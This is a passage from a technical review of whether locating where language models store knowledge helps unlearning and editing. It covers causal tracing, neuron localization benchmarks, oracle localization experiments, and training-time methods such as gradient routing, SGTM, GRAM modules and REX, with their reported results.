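Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same running state. Many layers could then store a given fact, and some of them happen to. On this account, tracing finds where the state carries information about the fact, which need not be where an edit works best. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

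All these scores measure outputs, so even on the erasure task, an edit that only suppressed the old fact could get a perfect score. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about how to control a model's outputs than about how to remove a fact from its weights. They also come from short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters.

### Neurons that serve more than one text

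A layer is a coarse unit, and locating individual neurons might give better guidance. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) built two benchmarks to measure how well methods do this, and tested five, including Activations and the stepwise neuron scores.

In the first benchmark, the researchers chose which weights would store each sentence, so the right answer was known. They used models trained on text from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became known that year, such as a variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of a model's value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then tested how well each localization method found the neurons whose vectors had been trained. The best method, Hard Concrete, learns an adjustable gate for every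 neuron, so that the model can still produce the sentence with as few open gates as possible. When 0.1% of the vectors had been trained, selecting 0.5% of the neurons with this method found more than 80% of the right ones in three of four models. A random selection of the same size would find about 0.5% of them.

The second benchmark used passages that models had memorized during pretraining, where nobody knows the true location. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that a method selected for one passage. They measured how far the model's accuracy fell on that passage and on the other memorized passages. These are the results for Pythia 6.9B with 0.5% of neurons switched off:

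| Method | Fall on the target passage (points) | Fall on other memorized passages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Stepwise neuron scores | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All the methods found neurons that matter to the target passage, but the methods that damaged the target most also did the most damage elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address hurt other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, describe the neurons as "largely shared" across passages. That is stronger than these figures support, since even with Hard Concrete the target lost about four times as much as the other passages.

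Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the models really do use the same neurons for related passages. If the models do share neurons, no method can perfectly localize a single passage. Changing the shared neurons to remove one address, or to write in a new one, would harm others. This would be the neuron-level version of the problem with overlapping keys.

The passages they study are also memorized word for word, which they distinguish from knowing a fact that people can express in many ways. We therefore can't assume that facts are shared among neurons to the same extent.

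### Located vectors against a random draw

The practical test of a localization method for unlearning is whether it chooses better weights than chance. Lee and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, using TOFU, a dataset of questions about fictitious authors. They scored the value vectors with Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE, then applied negative preference optimization to the top 10% from each method and, as a control, to a random 10%.

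Unlearning methods can look better or worse depending on when one stops, because forgetting and damage usually increase together. Lee and colleagues therefore used two scores that take the trade-off into account. The first starts from extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer the model can produce without help:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

Here |y| is the length of the answer, and k is the earliest point from which the model can complete it word for word. If the model needs the first quarter of an answer, ES is 0.75. Forget strength is 1 − ES on the forget set, and retain strength is ES on the retain set. To get a whole range of results from one run, they blended the weights of the original model, θ_o, with those of the unlearned model, θ_u:

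$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and plotted retain strength against forget strength. AUES is the area under this curve. A model that started with perfect recall would score 0.5 if it lost both sets at the same rate, and 1 if it lost only the forget set.

The second score, MU95, measures forgetting at a fixed loss of general utility. Lee and colleagues find the blend at which the model's utility has dropped to 95% of its original value, then measure TOFU's forget quality there. Forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the model behaves differently on the forget set from a model that never saw that data. The reported values are evidently logarithms of p-values, so 0 is ideal and large negative numbers mean a clear difference.

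| Vectors updated | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo AUES | OLMo MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| *WAGLE* | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random draw had the best score in every column, though some of the margins are tiny. In follow-up tests on Llama, *WAGLE* did better on AUES by 0.005 twice, once with 5% of the vectors and once with RMU as the unlearning method, but it did worse on MU95 both times. *WAGLE*'s original procedure, which works on individual weights, also did worse than a random selection of the same size on both scores.

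The learning rates may help explain what went wrong. Lee and colleagues adjusted them to bring each model close to complete forgetting. On both Llama and OLMo, the random vectors needed a rate six times as high as the vectors from Activations or *WAGLE*. The selected vectors therefore seem to have had more influence on the forget set, but apparently they had just as much extra influence on the retain set. One possible reason is that both sets consist of questions about invented authors, and some vectors may help with all of them. This would resemble the confusion among addresses that Chang and colleagues found.

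### When the true location is known

A poor result for three methods might only mean that the methods missed the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues set up oracle localization, in which the experimenters know the storage location because they fixed it:

1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the retain set only. The result, θ_r, is the ideal outcome of unlearning, as it never saw the forget set.
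2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice from this starting point. One run updated the 10% that held the knowledge, and the other updated a different random 10%.

They did this with NPO, DPO, RMU and WGA, a version of gradient ascent that gives more weight to words to which the model assigns a high probability. The table gives the score for the random vectors first and for the known location second, averaged over five random selections.

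| Method | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo AUES | OLMo MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 / 0.593 | −10.33 / −10.00 | 0.609 / 0.605 | −13.88 / −13.77 |
| NPO | 0.625 / 0.619 | −9.45 / −8.56 | 0.638 / 0.639 | −14.19 / −14.33 |
| DPO | 0.497 / 0.492 | −13.26 / −13.60 | 0.561 / 0.568 | −13.62 / −13.52 |
| RMU | 0.506 / 0.502 | −13.75 / −13.64 | 0.437 / 0.439 | −12.95 / −13.62 |

The known location did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.31 to 0.72). On another dataset, of synthetic personal records, the known location scored 0.482 and random vectors scored 0.473 (p = 0.44).

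Five selections are too few to rule out a small advantage, but they suggest any advantage is minor. Changing the location moved the average AUES on TOFU by at most 0.007, while changing the method from RMU to NPO on OLMo moved it by about 0.2.

A more serious doubt is that the methods may make poor use of any location, in which case comparing locations may not reveal much. Even the best MU95 score, −8.56, indicates a model that is easy to distinguish from one that never learned the material. All four methods train towards a goal set at the model's output or, for RMU, at one layer's state, and none specifies what each value vector should become.

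Lee and colleagues addressed this by giving training a much more precise target. They minimized the distance between each feed-forward layer's output, M, and the output of the same layer in the ideal model:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \lVert M^{\ell}_{\theta}(x) - M^{\ell}_{\theta_r}(x) \rVert^2$$

Nobody could do this in practice, because anyone who had θ_r wouldn't need to unlearn anything. But the test strongly favours the known location. The starting model differs from θ_r only in the vectors that learned the forget set, so restoring their old values would bring the loss to exactly zero, which isn't guaranteed for other vectors. Even so, on Llama, three random selections of vectors matched the ideal outputs about as well as the true location did.

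For example, suppose a question about an invented author activates two entries of a feed-forward layer with strengths 1 and 0.5, and learning the answer added (0, 3) to the first entry's value vector. Subtracting (0, 3) from that vector removes the answer. Subtracting (0, 6) from the second entry's value vector has the same effect on the output, because 0.5 × 6 = 3, so it also removes the answer.

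The two changes differ on other inputs. If a rephrased question activates only the first entry, the second change leaves the answer in place. If an unrelated question activates only the second entry, the output is off by (0, −6). A real layer has thousands of entries, so training can probably find a combination that avoids most of these errors on the training questions. But the second change is still suppression, because the learned (0, 3) remains in the first vector. Equal scores in the experiment could therefore hide a difference between removing knowledge and cancelling it. Lee and colleagues chose extraction strength because it is supposed to reflect the knowledge in the weights better than older measures do, but it is still calculated from outputs, and they didn't run a relearning test.

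### How far the sceptical results reach

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at feed-forward layers. Chang and colleagues also looked only at these layers. Attention heads, some of which also encode facts, could behave differently. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling certain heads can remove or alter particular capabilities.

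Lee and colleagues also stored the facts in an artificial way. A model doesn't normally learn 400 questions by training a scattered tenth of its value vectors after everything else is in place. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 such vectors per layer, so both the known location and the random set it was compared with had roughly 1,400 in every layer. The experiment therefore shows that it hardly mattered which vectors they updated within a layer, but not whether the choice of layer matters. Hase and colleagues found that it matters a great deal, although their traces didn't predict which layers were good to edit for a given fact. An editor can find those layers by trying edits at different depths, without locating the fact.

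Researchers still disagree about how general the sceptical results are. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), many studies of unlearning and editing report that located components do far better than random ones. It argues that localization results go out of date as further training moves the computation elsewhere in the network, but that the feed-forward parts behind factual knowledge move relatively little. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Lee and colleagues, who found no benefit from localization in those same parts. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a middle position, treating location as one factor in deciding which weights to update. Boglioni and colleagues and Guo and colleagues tested whether removed knowledge could be recovered, and both groups found that precise localization helps.

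If the sceptics are right, better localization would help with neither removal nor insertion. In Hase and colleagues' results, tracing adds at most 0.3 points for erasing a fact and 0.2 for writing a false one. For new knowledge, Chang and colleagues didn't need to search for a suitable location. They got models to memorize a new sentence in a random 0.1% of their value vectors, which is about 300 of 307,200 in a network the size of GPT-2 XL. But memorizing a sentence is much less demanding than being able to use what it says.

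In that case, unlearning research's methods for locating knowledge would contribute little to editing or insertion, however accurate they became. Removing and writing knowledge could still be one operation, because the rank-one formula takes the layer as given and would remain just as useful for both if many layers worked equally well. Anything that transferred from unlearning would have to come from the update itself, including the ways of protecting other knowledge from it.

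## The case for fixing the location of knowledge during training

In the oracle experiment by Lee and colleagues, restoring the chosen value vectors to their earlier values would have removed everything the model had learned from the forget set. On the third view, developers should create this situation on purpose by deciding during training which weights will hold a body of knowledge. They can then remove that knowledge by deleting those weights, and insert new knowledge by adding a part to the network or switching one on.

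### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting the developer choose which weights each example can change. The model makes its prediction as usual, and the difference comes in the backward pass. The gradient of the loss L at a point v is a sum over the later points u that v feeds into, and gradient routing gives each of these connections a weight α that depends on the training example:

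$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting an α to 0 blocks the signal along its connection, so the example doesn't update weights that the signal could reach only through that connection.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. A second decoder, given only the half for 5 to 9, could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same output for all the others. We wouldn't expect such a clean split without routing, because a network trained on only one group of digits also encoded the other group quite well.

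Their unlearning procedure has three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On selected words in the forget set, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on the retain set to repair any damage.

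Cloud and colleagues tested their procedure on a small language model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. The usual baseline for such methods is data filtering, which means training without the unwanted text. When they had labels for only part of the forget set, their procedure removed the capability better than filtering did.

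### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). Before training, they dedicate a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer to the target subject. In their largest model these were 1 of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They then divide the training text into three groups and treat each differently:

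| Training text | What the model uses to predict it | Dedicated weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget: labelled as the target subject | The whole network | Learn | Don't learn |
| Retain: confidently labelled as something else | The network with the dedicated weights set to zero | Don't learn | Learn |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | Learn | Learn |

After training, they permanently set the dedicated weights to zero. The retain text prepares the model for this because it trains the other weights to work without them. A small amount of retain text seems to be enough. In the Wikipedia experiment described below, 10% of the text on other subjects went into the retain group, and the rest counted as unlabelled.

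SGTM computes all gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. The earlier method blocked gradients inside the network, which also changed the gradients of weights that were supposed to learn as usual. It also let forget text update the matrix that holds a feed-forward layer's value vectors. In the Wikipedia experiment, the earlier method ended training with losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached after about 20% of its run.

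### Absorption

Developers who can label the forget set well enough to route it could instead leave it out of the training data. Filtering is simpler and needs no extra compute, so the case for routing depends largely on text that the labels miss. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, and using it would discard more than 8% of the training data. A less aggressive classifier would let more hazardous text through, and a model trained on the filtered data would learn from all the hazardous text that remained.

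With routing, much of what a model learns from unlabelled text on the target subject also ends up in the dedicated weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one number in the residual stream of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

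The key-value reading of feed-forward layers suggests why this might happen. Since entry i adds m_i v_i to the layer's output, the gradient for its value vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = m_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{output}}$$

Suppose training on labelled examples has made a dedicated entry respond to biology text with strength 4, while a general entry responds with strength 0.5. Under plain gradient descent, a new biology article changes the dedicated entry's value vector eight times as much as the general one's, whether or not the article is labelled. This strengthens the dedicated entry's contribution on similar text and leaves less for the general weights to learn.

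Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the dedicated weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights. With filtering, the figure would be 100% by definition. Leakage fell steadily as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

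Gradient measurements only partly support absorption. When Shilov and colleagues turned off all masking, Spanish text still produced much larger relative updates in the dedicated weights than English text. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the other weights, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

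### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

In the more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with articles labelled by an existing topic classifier. The aim was to remove knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

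They then trained each finished model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model that had learned from everything:

| Model | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU applied after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

The original training set contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. To recover, the SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount, which is close to learning the subject from scratch, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. SGTM also left the model slightly worse at general topics, which could have slowed its recovery. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general ability. The SGTM model still took about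 as long to recover fully as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that part of the knowledge was only superficially removed.

SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, or 5% according to the paper's appendix. It slowed the learning of neighbouring subjects much more. An ordinary model could have matched SGTM's final performance on medicine, chemistry and the environment with 38% less compute. It could have matched the weak filter's performance with 7% less and the strict filter's with 67% less. Fixing the location of knowledge therefore doesn't solve the problem of knowledge that overlaps.

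### Modules that developers can switch on and off

SGTM produces one removable part. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), widens every feed-forward layer with a small group of extra neurons for each restricted domain. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

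where E_1 is the general part and is always on, the other E_i are the auxiliary modules, and each m_i is a switch set to 0 or 1. The developer sets the switches, so the model doesn't have to learn which module to use.

When the training text is about virology, for example, the general part and the virology module predict it together, and the module always learns from it. The general weights, which include the attention layers, learn from only 30% of these batches in the smallest model and 50% in an 800-million-parameter one. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler rule that freezes the general weights on all such text. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that general ability doesn't depend on which modules are on.

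Roland and colleagues measure the results by Compute Ratio, which turns a model's loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and fit a curve to its loss on each domain. For a model M and domain D, with ℓ for the final loss and L_D⁻¹(ℓ) for the training step at which the baseline reached that loss,

$$\text{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(\text{baseline}, D)\big)}$$

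If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and reached M's virology loss at step 6,000, M's ratio for virology is 0.6. A successful removal won't bring the ratio close to zero, because a model learns a lot about how scientific papers are written from general text. The fair target is the ratio of a model that was never trained on the domain.

The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and 2 million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own module. The table gives average ratios for general text, topics meant to be kept, and topics meant to be removed, before and after fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. DEMix is an older modular design.

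| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM matched filtering closely in every column and needed one training run instead of five. Fine-tuning undid almost all of MaxEnt's removal. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20, the gap between kept and removed topics narrowed a little but remained.

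The 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each module had 49 million parameters. On general text, kept domains and removed domains, GRAM's results again came close to those of filtering. Fine-tuning mostly restored the knowledge that MaxEnt had removed.

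Four modules can be switched on or off in sixteen combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. The main experiments measured the model with no modules on, with each one alone and with all four together, so most combinations remain untested. Still, virology performance stayed the same with all four on, even though labelled training had never used more than one module at a time.

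Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, except that virology performance jumped in the only run at 5 billion. They have not explained the jump, but suspect that their settings interacted badly with the larger size. As models grew, those without a domain's knowledge fell further behind the baseline in that domain, and fine-tuning recovered less.

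Part of that trend comes from how Roland and colleagues ran the test. They fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per domain at every model size, while the training data grew with the model. That was about a fifth of the domain's original text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. They also point out in their blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed domains in absolute terms. A widening gap from the baseline therefore doesn't mean that a larger model knows less.

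Finally, they hid half of the labels in a 400-million-parameter experiment. On unlabelled text, GRAM trained the whole model with every module switched on. After all the modules were removed, its ratio for the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM's ratio for general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. This is the clearest advantage of routing over filtering in these experiments, but they removed labels at random, and real labelling errors tend to concentrate in the hard cases. They also had to make the modules much smaller to get this result, and they measured the model only with every module off, so we don't know how useful the small modules would have been when switched on.

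### Adding a domain with LoRA adapters

The LoRA comparison is especially relevant to knowledge insertion because LoRA adds each domain after general training. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained one set of LoRA matrices per domain on a mix of that domain's text and general text. They remove a domain by leaving its matrices off.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a domain into a separate part, with the rest of the model frozen, achieved nearly everything that routing did. At 800 million parameters, this method did about as well as GRAM on general text, kept domains and removed domains, and it resisted later fine-tuning about as well. The two also performed similarly in the scaling runs. Removal works because the frozen model never saw the domain.

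GRAM and LoRA differed in two tests. With half the labels hidden, LoRA did no better than filtering (0.85), because the general model had already trained on the unlabelled domain text. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four adapters together, performance fell in every category, unlike with GRAM. They don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. The methods differ because of how they trained the added part, not its shape, since in a smaller experiment GRAM built from LoRA matrices behaved much like GRAM built from extra neurons.

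The main setting probably favoured LoRA because each domain had only 40 million tokens. LoRA's small matrices may not have room for a domain with billions of tokens. Roland and colleagues say that adapters may not stay competitive when fine-tuning is longer.

### Moving knowledge in a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require training from scratch, so they can't be applied to existing models. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues presented REX, a method that moves knowledge within an already trained model, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, whose feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

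REX goes through these steps:

1. In each layer, count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. Copy the eight experts with the largest difference in favour of hazardous text, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts and can't use the copies. Additional losses teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
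3. Remove the copies, then apply a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open models, with these WMDP biology scores in percent (guessing gives 25%):

| Model | Original | Copies removed | Copies removed, then RMU | Copies put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 80.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 71.0 |

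The copies held some specific knowledge, since removing the same number of random original experts from Intern-S2 barely changed its score. But removing the copies left all three models far above chance, so most of the reduction came from RMU, which tends to suppress knowledge. RMU alone brought Qwen3.5 down to 41.6%.

The last column, the most interesting for insertion, shows that putting the copies back raised Qwen3.5's score by 48 points without further training. Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in the copies. That may be largely right, but the rest of the model could still answer 62.9% of the questions before RMU disrupted it. The copies may therefore restore some answers by carrying biology text past the disrupted experts rather than by supplying the knowledge.

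Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material filtered out. Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% when they removed the copies after fine-tuning and 63.0% when they removed them before. The other two models scored 64.6% and 55.7% when the copies were removed first. Anyone who downloads the released model gets it with the copies already removed. Since the fine-tuning text contained no life science, the recovered knowledge must already have been in the remaining weights.

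### The off switch as an on switch

Roland and colleagues show that a GRAM module can be turned on gradually. Multiplying its output by a number that rises from 0 to 1 brings performance on its domain back up to the baseline's level, while general performance stays the same. A developer could use this to sell or grant access to a capability. But the model learned the domain during pretraining, by predicting ordinary text, so scaling the module's output controls access to that knowledge without adding to it.

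To add a domain that wasn't in the original training, a developer would have to train a new module on top of the existing model, as the LoRA adapters do. The adapters' good results suggest that adding a removable domain to a finished model is feasible at this scale, and they give no reason to think it requires an advance in unlearning.

The design came largely from work on capability. Gururangan and colleagues introduced DEMix in 2021 to help language models specialize in different kinds of text. It gives each domain its own expert in every layer, and disabling an expert approximates a model that never trained on that domain. DEMix did badly in the comparison above because it has no shared feed-forward part, so every expert must learn basic English from its own small share of the stories. GRAM fixes this with a general part that is always active. Roland and colleagues also cite continual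 learning methods, some from 2016 to 2018, that reserve weights for each task or grow the network as tasks arrive.

Research on removing knowledge has produced two techniques that could help with inserting it. Absorption would let a module learn from unsorted text, and switching on random modules during general training could make later additions less disruptive. The evidence for both is early and comes from experiments designed to test removal.

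Designing a model so that knowledge can be removed can also make it learn that knowledge less well. Shilov and colleagues trained their default Wikipedia model on all the biology text, but even before they zeroed the dedicated weights, an ordinary model could have matched its biology performance with 85% less compute. Sixty-four neurons and one head per layer had to learn nearly the whole subject. When the researchers enlarged the dedicated part and let biology text update some of the shared weights, this compute penalty fell to 30%, and zeroing the dedicated weights still raised it to 88%.

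GRAM has the same trade-off, which the developer controls by choosing how often the general weights learn from domain text. On the children's stories, never letting them learn from domain text gave a ratio of 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed ones. Always letting them do so raised the ratios to 1.04 and 0.89. Someone who only wants to insert knowledge would choose the second setting, or something close to it, and accept that the knowledge can't be cleanly removed later.

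These modules also hold whole domains, so a developer still needs an editing method to change a single wrong or outdated fact inside a virology module. Roland and colleagues mention a concurrent method by Ghosal and colleagues (2026) that isolates many individual facts, though at a single model size.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that these methods have been tested only on small models. SGTM's largest model had 254 million parameters and GRAM's had 5 billion, and both groups judged their results mainly by how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results. The scaling trends are encouraging, but Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will.

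Roland and colleagues also don't know what happens when developers turn a GRAM model into an assistant by training it to follow instructions. This training updates the whole network and could blur or strengthen the separation. REX provides some evidence, since its experts still held a distinct share of the hazardous knowledge after 250 million tokens of instruction training. But REX is a different method, tested on a different kind of model, and 250 million tokens is only a modest amount of training.

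Some knowledge may also be too entangled to separate. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this and say it applies to every method that shapes what a model can do, including filtering. The problem is likely to arise with skills. Text about virology is fairly easy to recognize, but finding software vulnerabilities draws on general programming ability, which developers want the model to keep.

A commenter on the version that Roland and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong raised a related worry, that a capable model could work out what is missing or learn it after release. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering, which is still worth doing. If a user supplies large amounts of virology material in the prompt, the developer of a closed model can monitor the prompt and step in. Deriving everything from such material also takes far more compute than recalling the answer.

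That is a reasonable defence for models that a company runs on its own servers. It doesn't help with open models, where nobody monitors the prompts, and it doesn't address models that keep learning after release. Such models would need some rule for where new knowledge goes. Without one, training on a later virology paper would update the general weights as in ordinary training, even though the module had been removed.

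## Whether updating the right weights makes removal last

In most existing models, nobody chose where knowledge would be stored, so anyone who wants to remove some of it has to search for it or work without knowing where it is. Hase and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found that knowing the location hardly helps, but they measured their models' answers right after the change, when suppression and removal can look the same. The difference shows when someone rephrases the question or trains the model further. Location matters more in experiments that include such tests.

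### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo and colleagues made the same edits to different parts of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In one condition, they edited the feed-forward layers that retrieve facts, which they had found using probes for facts about athletes and path patching for CounterFact. In another, they edited the components that causal tracing or attribution patching ranked highest. They also edited the whole model. Every edit used ordinary fine-tuning, with one loss for the facts to change, one for the facts to keep and one for general text.

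In one task, the models had to forget the sport of every basketball player. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Weights updated | Basketball players, trained prompt | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
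| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

Editing the components selected by attribution patching gave a perfect result on the trained prompt, but the model still picked basketball for three quarters of the players when the question offered four sports. Editing the lookup layers worked far better, but so did the unrestricted edit. The random components aren't a fair control, because editing them used settings tuned for causal tracing and didn't make the model forget the answers even on the trained prompt.

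This task also can't distinguish forgetting the players from avoiding the word "basketball". No retained athlete plays basketball, so a model that never gave that answer would get a perfect score. The 11% for the lookup layers is well below the 25% that guessing would give, which suggests that the model is avoiding the word to some extent.

A second task doesn't have this problem. Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and edited models to assign each athlete one of the other two sports. Nearly every edit worked on the trained prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the rate of choosing the new sport was over 40 percentage points higher for models edited in the lookup layers than for models edited anywhere else.

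A model probably gets from a stored fact to the answer differently when it answers a multiple-choice question than when it completes a sentence. Suppose an edit changes only the attention heads that copy "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name to the end of a sentence. The lookup layers still produce "basketball" at his name, and other heads that match names with answer options can still use it. Editing the lookup layers instead changes the information that all these heads receive.

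Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. As much as 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. In their appendix, however, edits to the whole model, to all feed-forward layers or to random components were competitive with edits to the lookup layers on this test. The result is therefore better evidence that causal tracing picks a bad place to edit than that the lookup layers are the only good one.

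Relearning tests were not very informative on the other tasks. When they changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, retraining on half of the athletes completely restored the original answers for the rest, since all of them had the same original sport. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the facts returned after any edit, so the test was too weak to separate the methods.

Probes gave a similar ranking for the edited athletes. After edits based on causal tracing or attribution patching, probes in the early layers still found the original sport for almost all of them. After edits to the lookup layers, probes found the new sport earlier and more consistently. Part of this difference follows from where the edits were, because changing a late layer can't alter the state in an earlier one. In Gemma 2 9B, the unrestricted edits and the edits to random feed-forward layers again did about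 as well.

Guo and colleagues think that causal tracing and attribution patching fail because they favour the components that extract an answer. The evidence is stronger for attribution patching, which, for 16 CounterFact facts, selected 60% of the feed-forward parameters involved in extraction and only 9% of those involved in lookup. Causal tracing selected similar shares of the two, 30% and 36%.

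These results are consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. The disagreement is over whether all methods of locating a fact are equally unhelpful.

### Personal data in assigned weights

Guo and colleagues had to infer where their models look up facts. Boglioni and colleagues removed that uncertainty with LACUNA, a July 2026 testbed built on 1B and 7B OLMo models. They continued the models' pretraining on 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with text and questions about 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, none of them in the last two layers. Text about a group updated only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all the weights.

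Boglioni and colleagues tested four kinds of data separately: email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each, they chose 100 people to forget from three of the groups and 100 to keep from the other three. The model had memorized the details of all these people. When they had given each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorized enough to be useful.

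Localization precision measures whether an unlearning method changes the weights that hold the forget set more than it changes the others. Each weight gets a score s, such as the size of its change. If i is a random weight that holds the forget set and j is a random weight that doesn't, the precision is

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_i = s_j)$$

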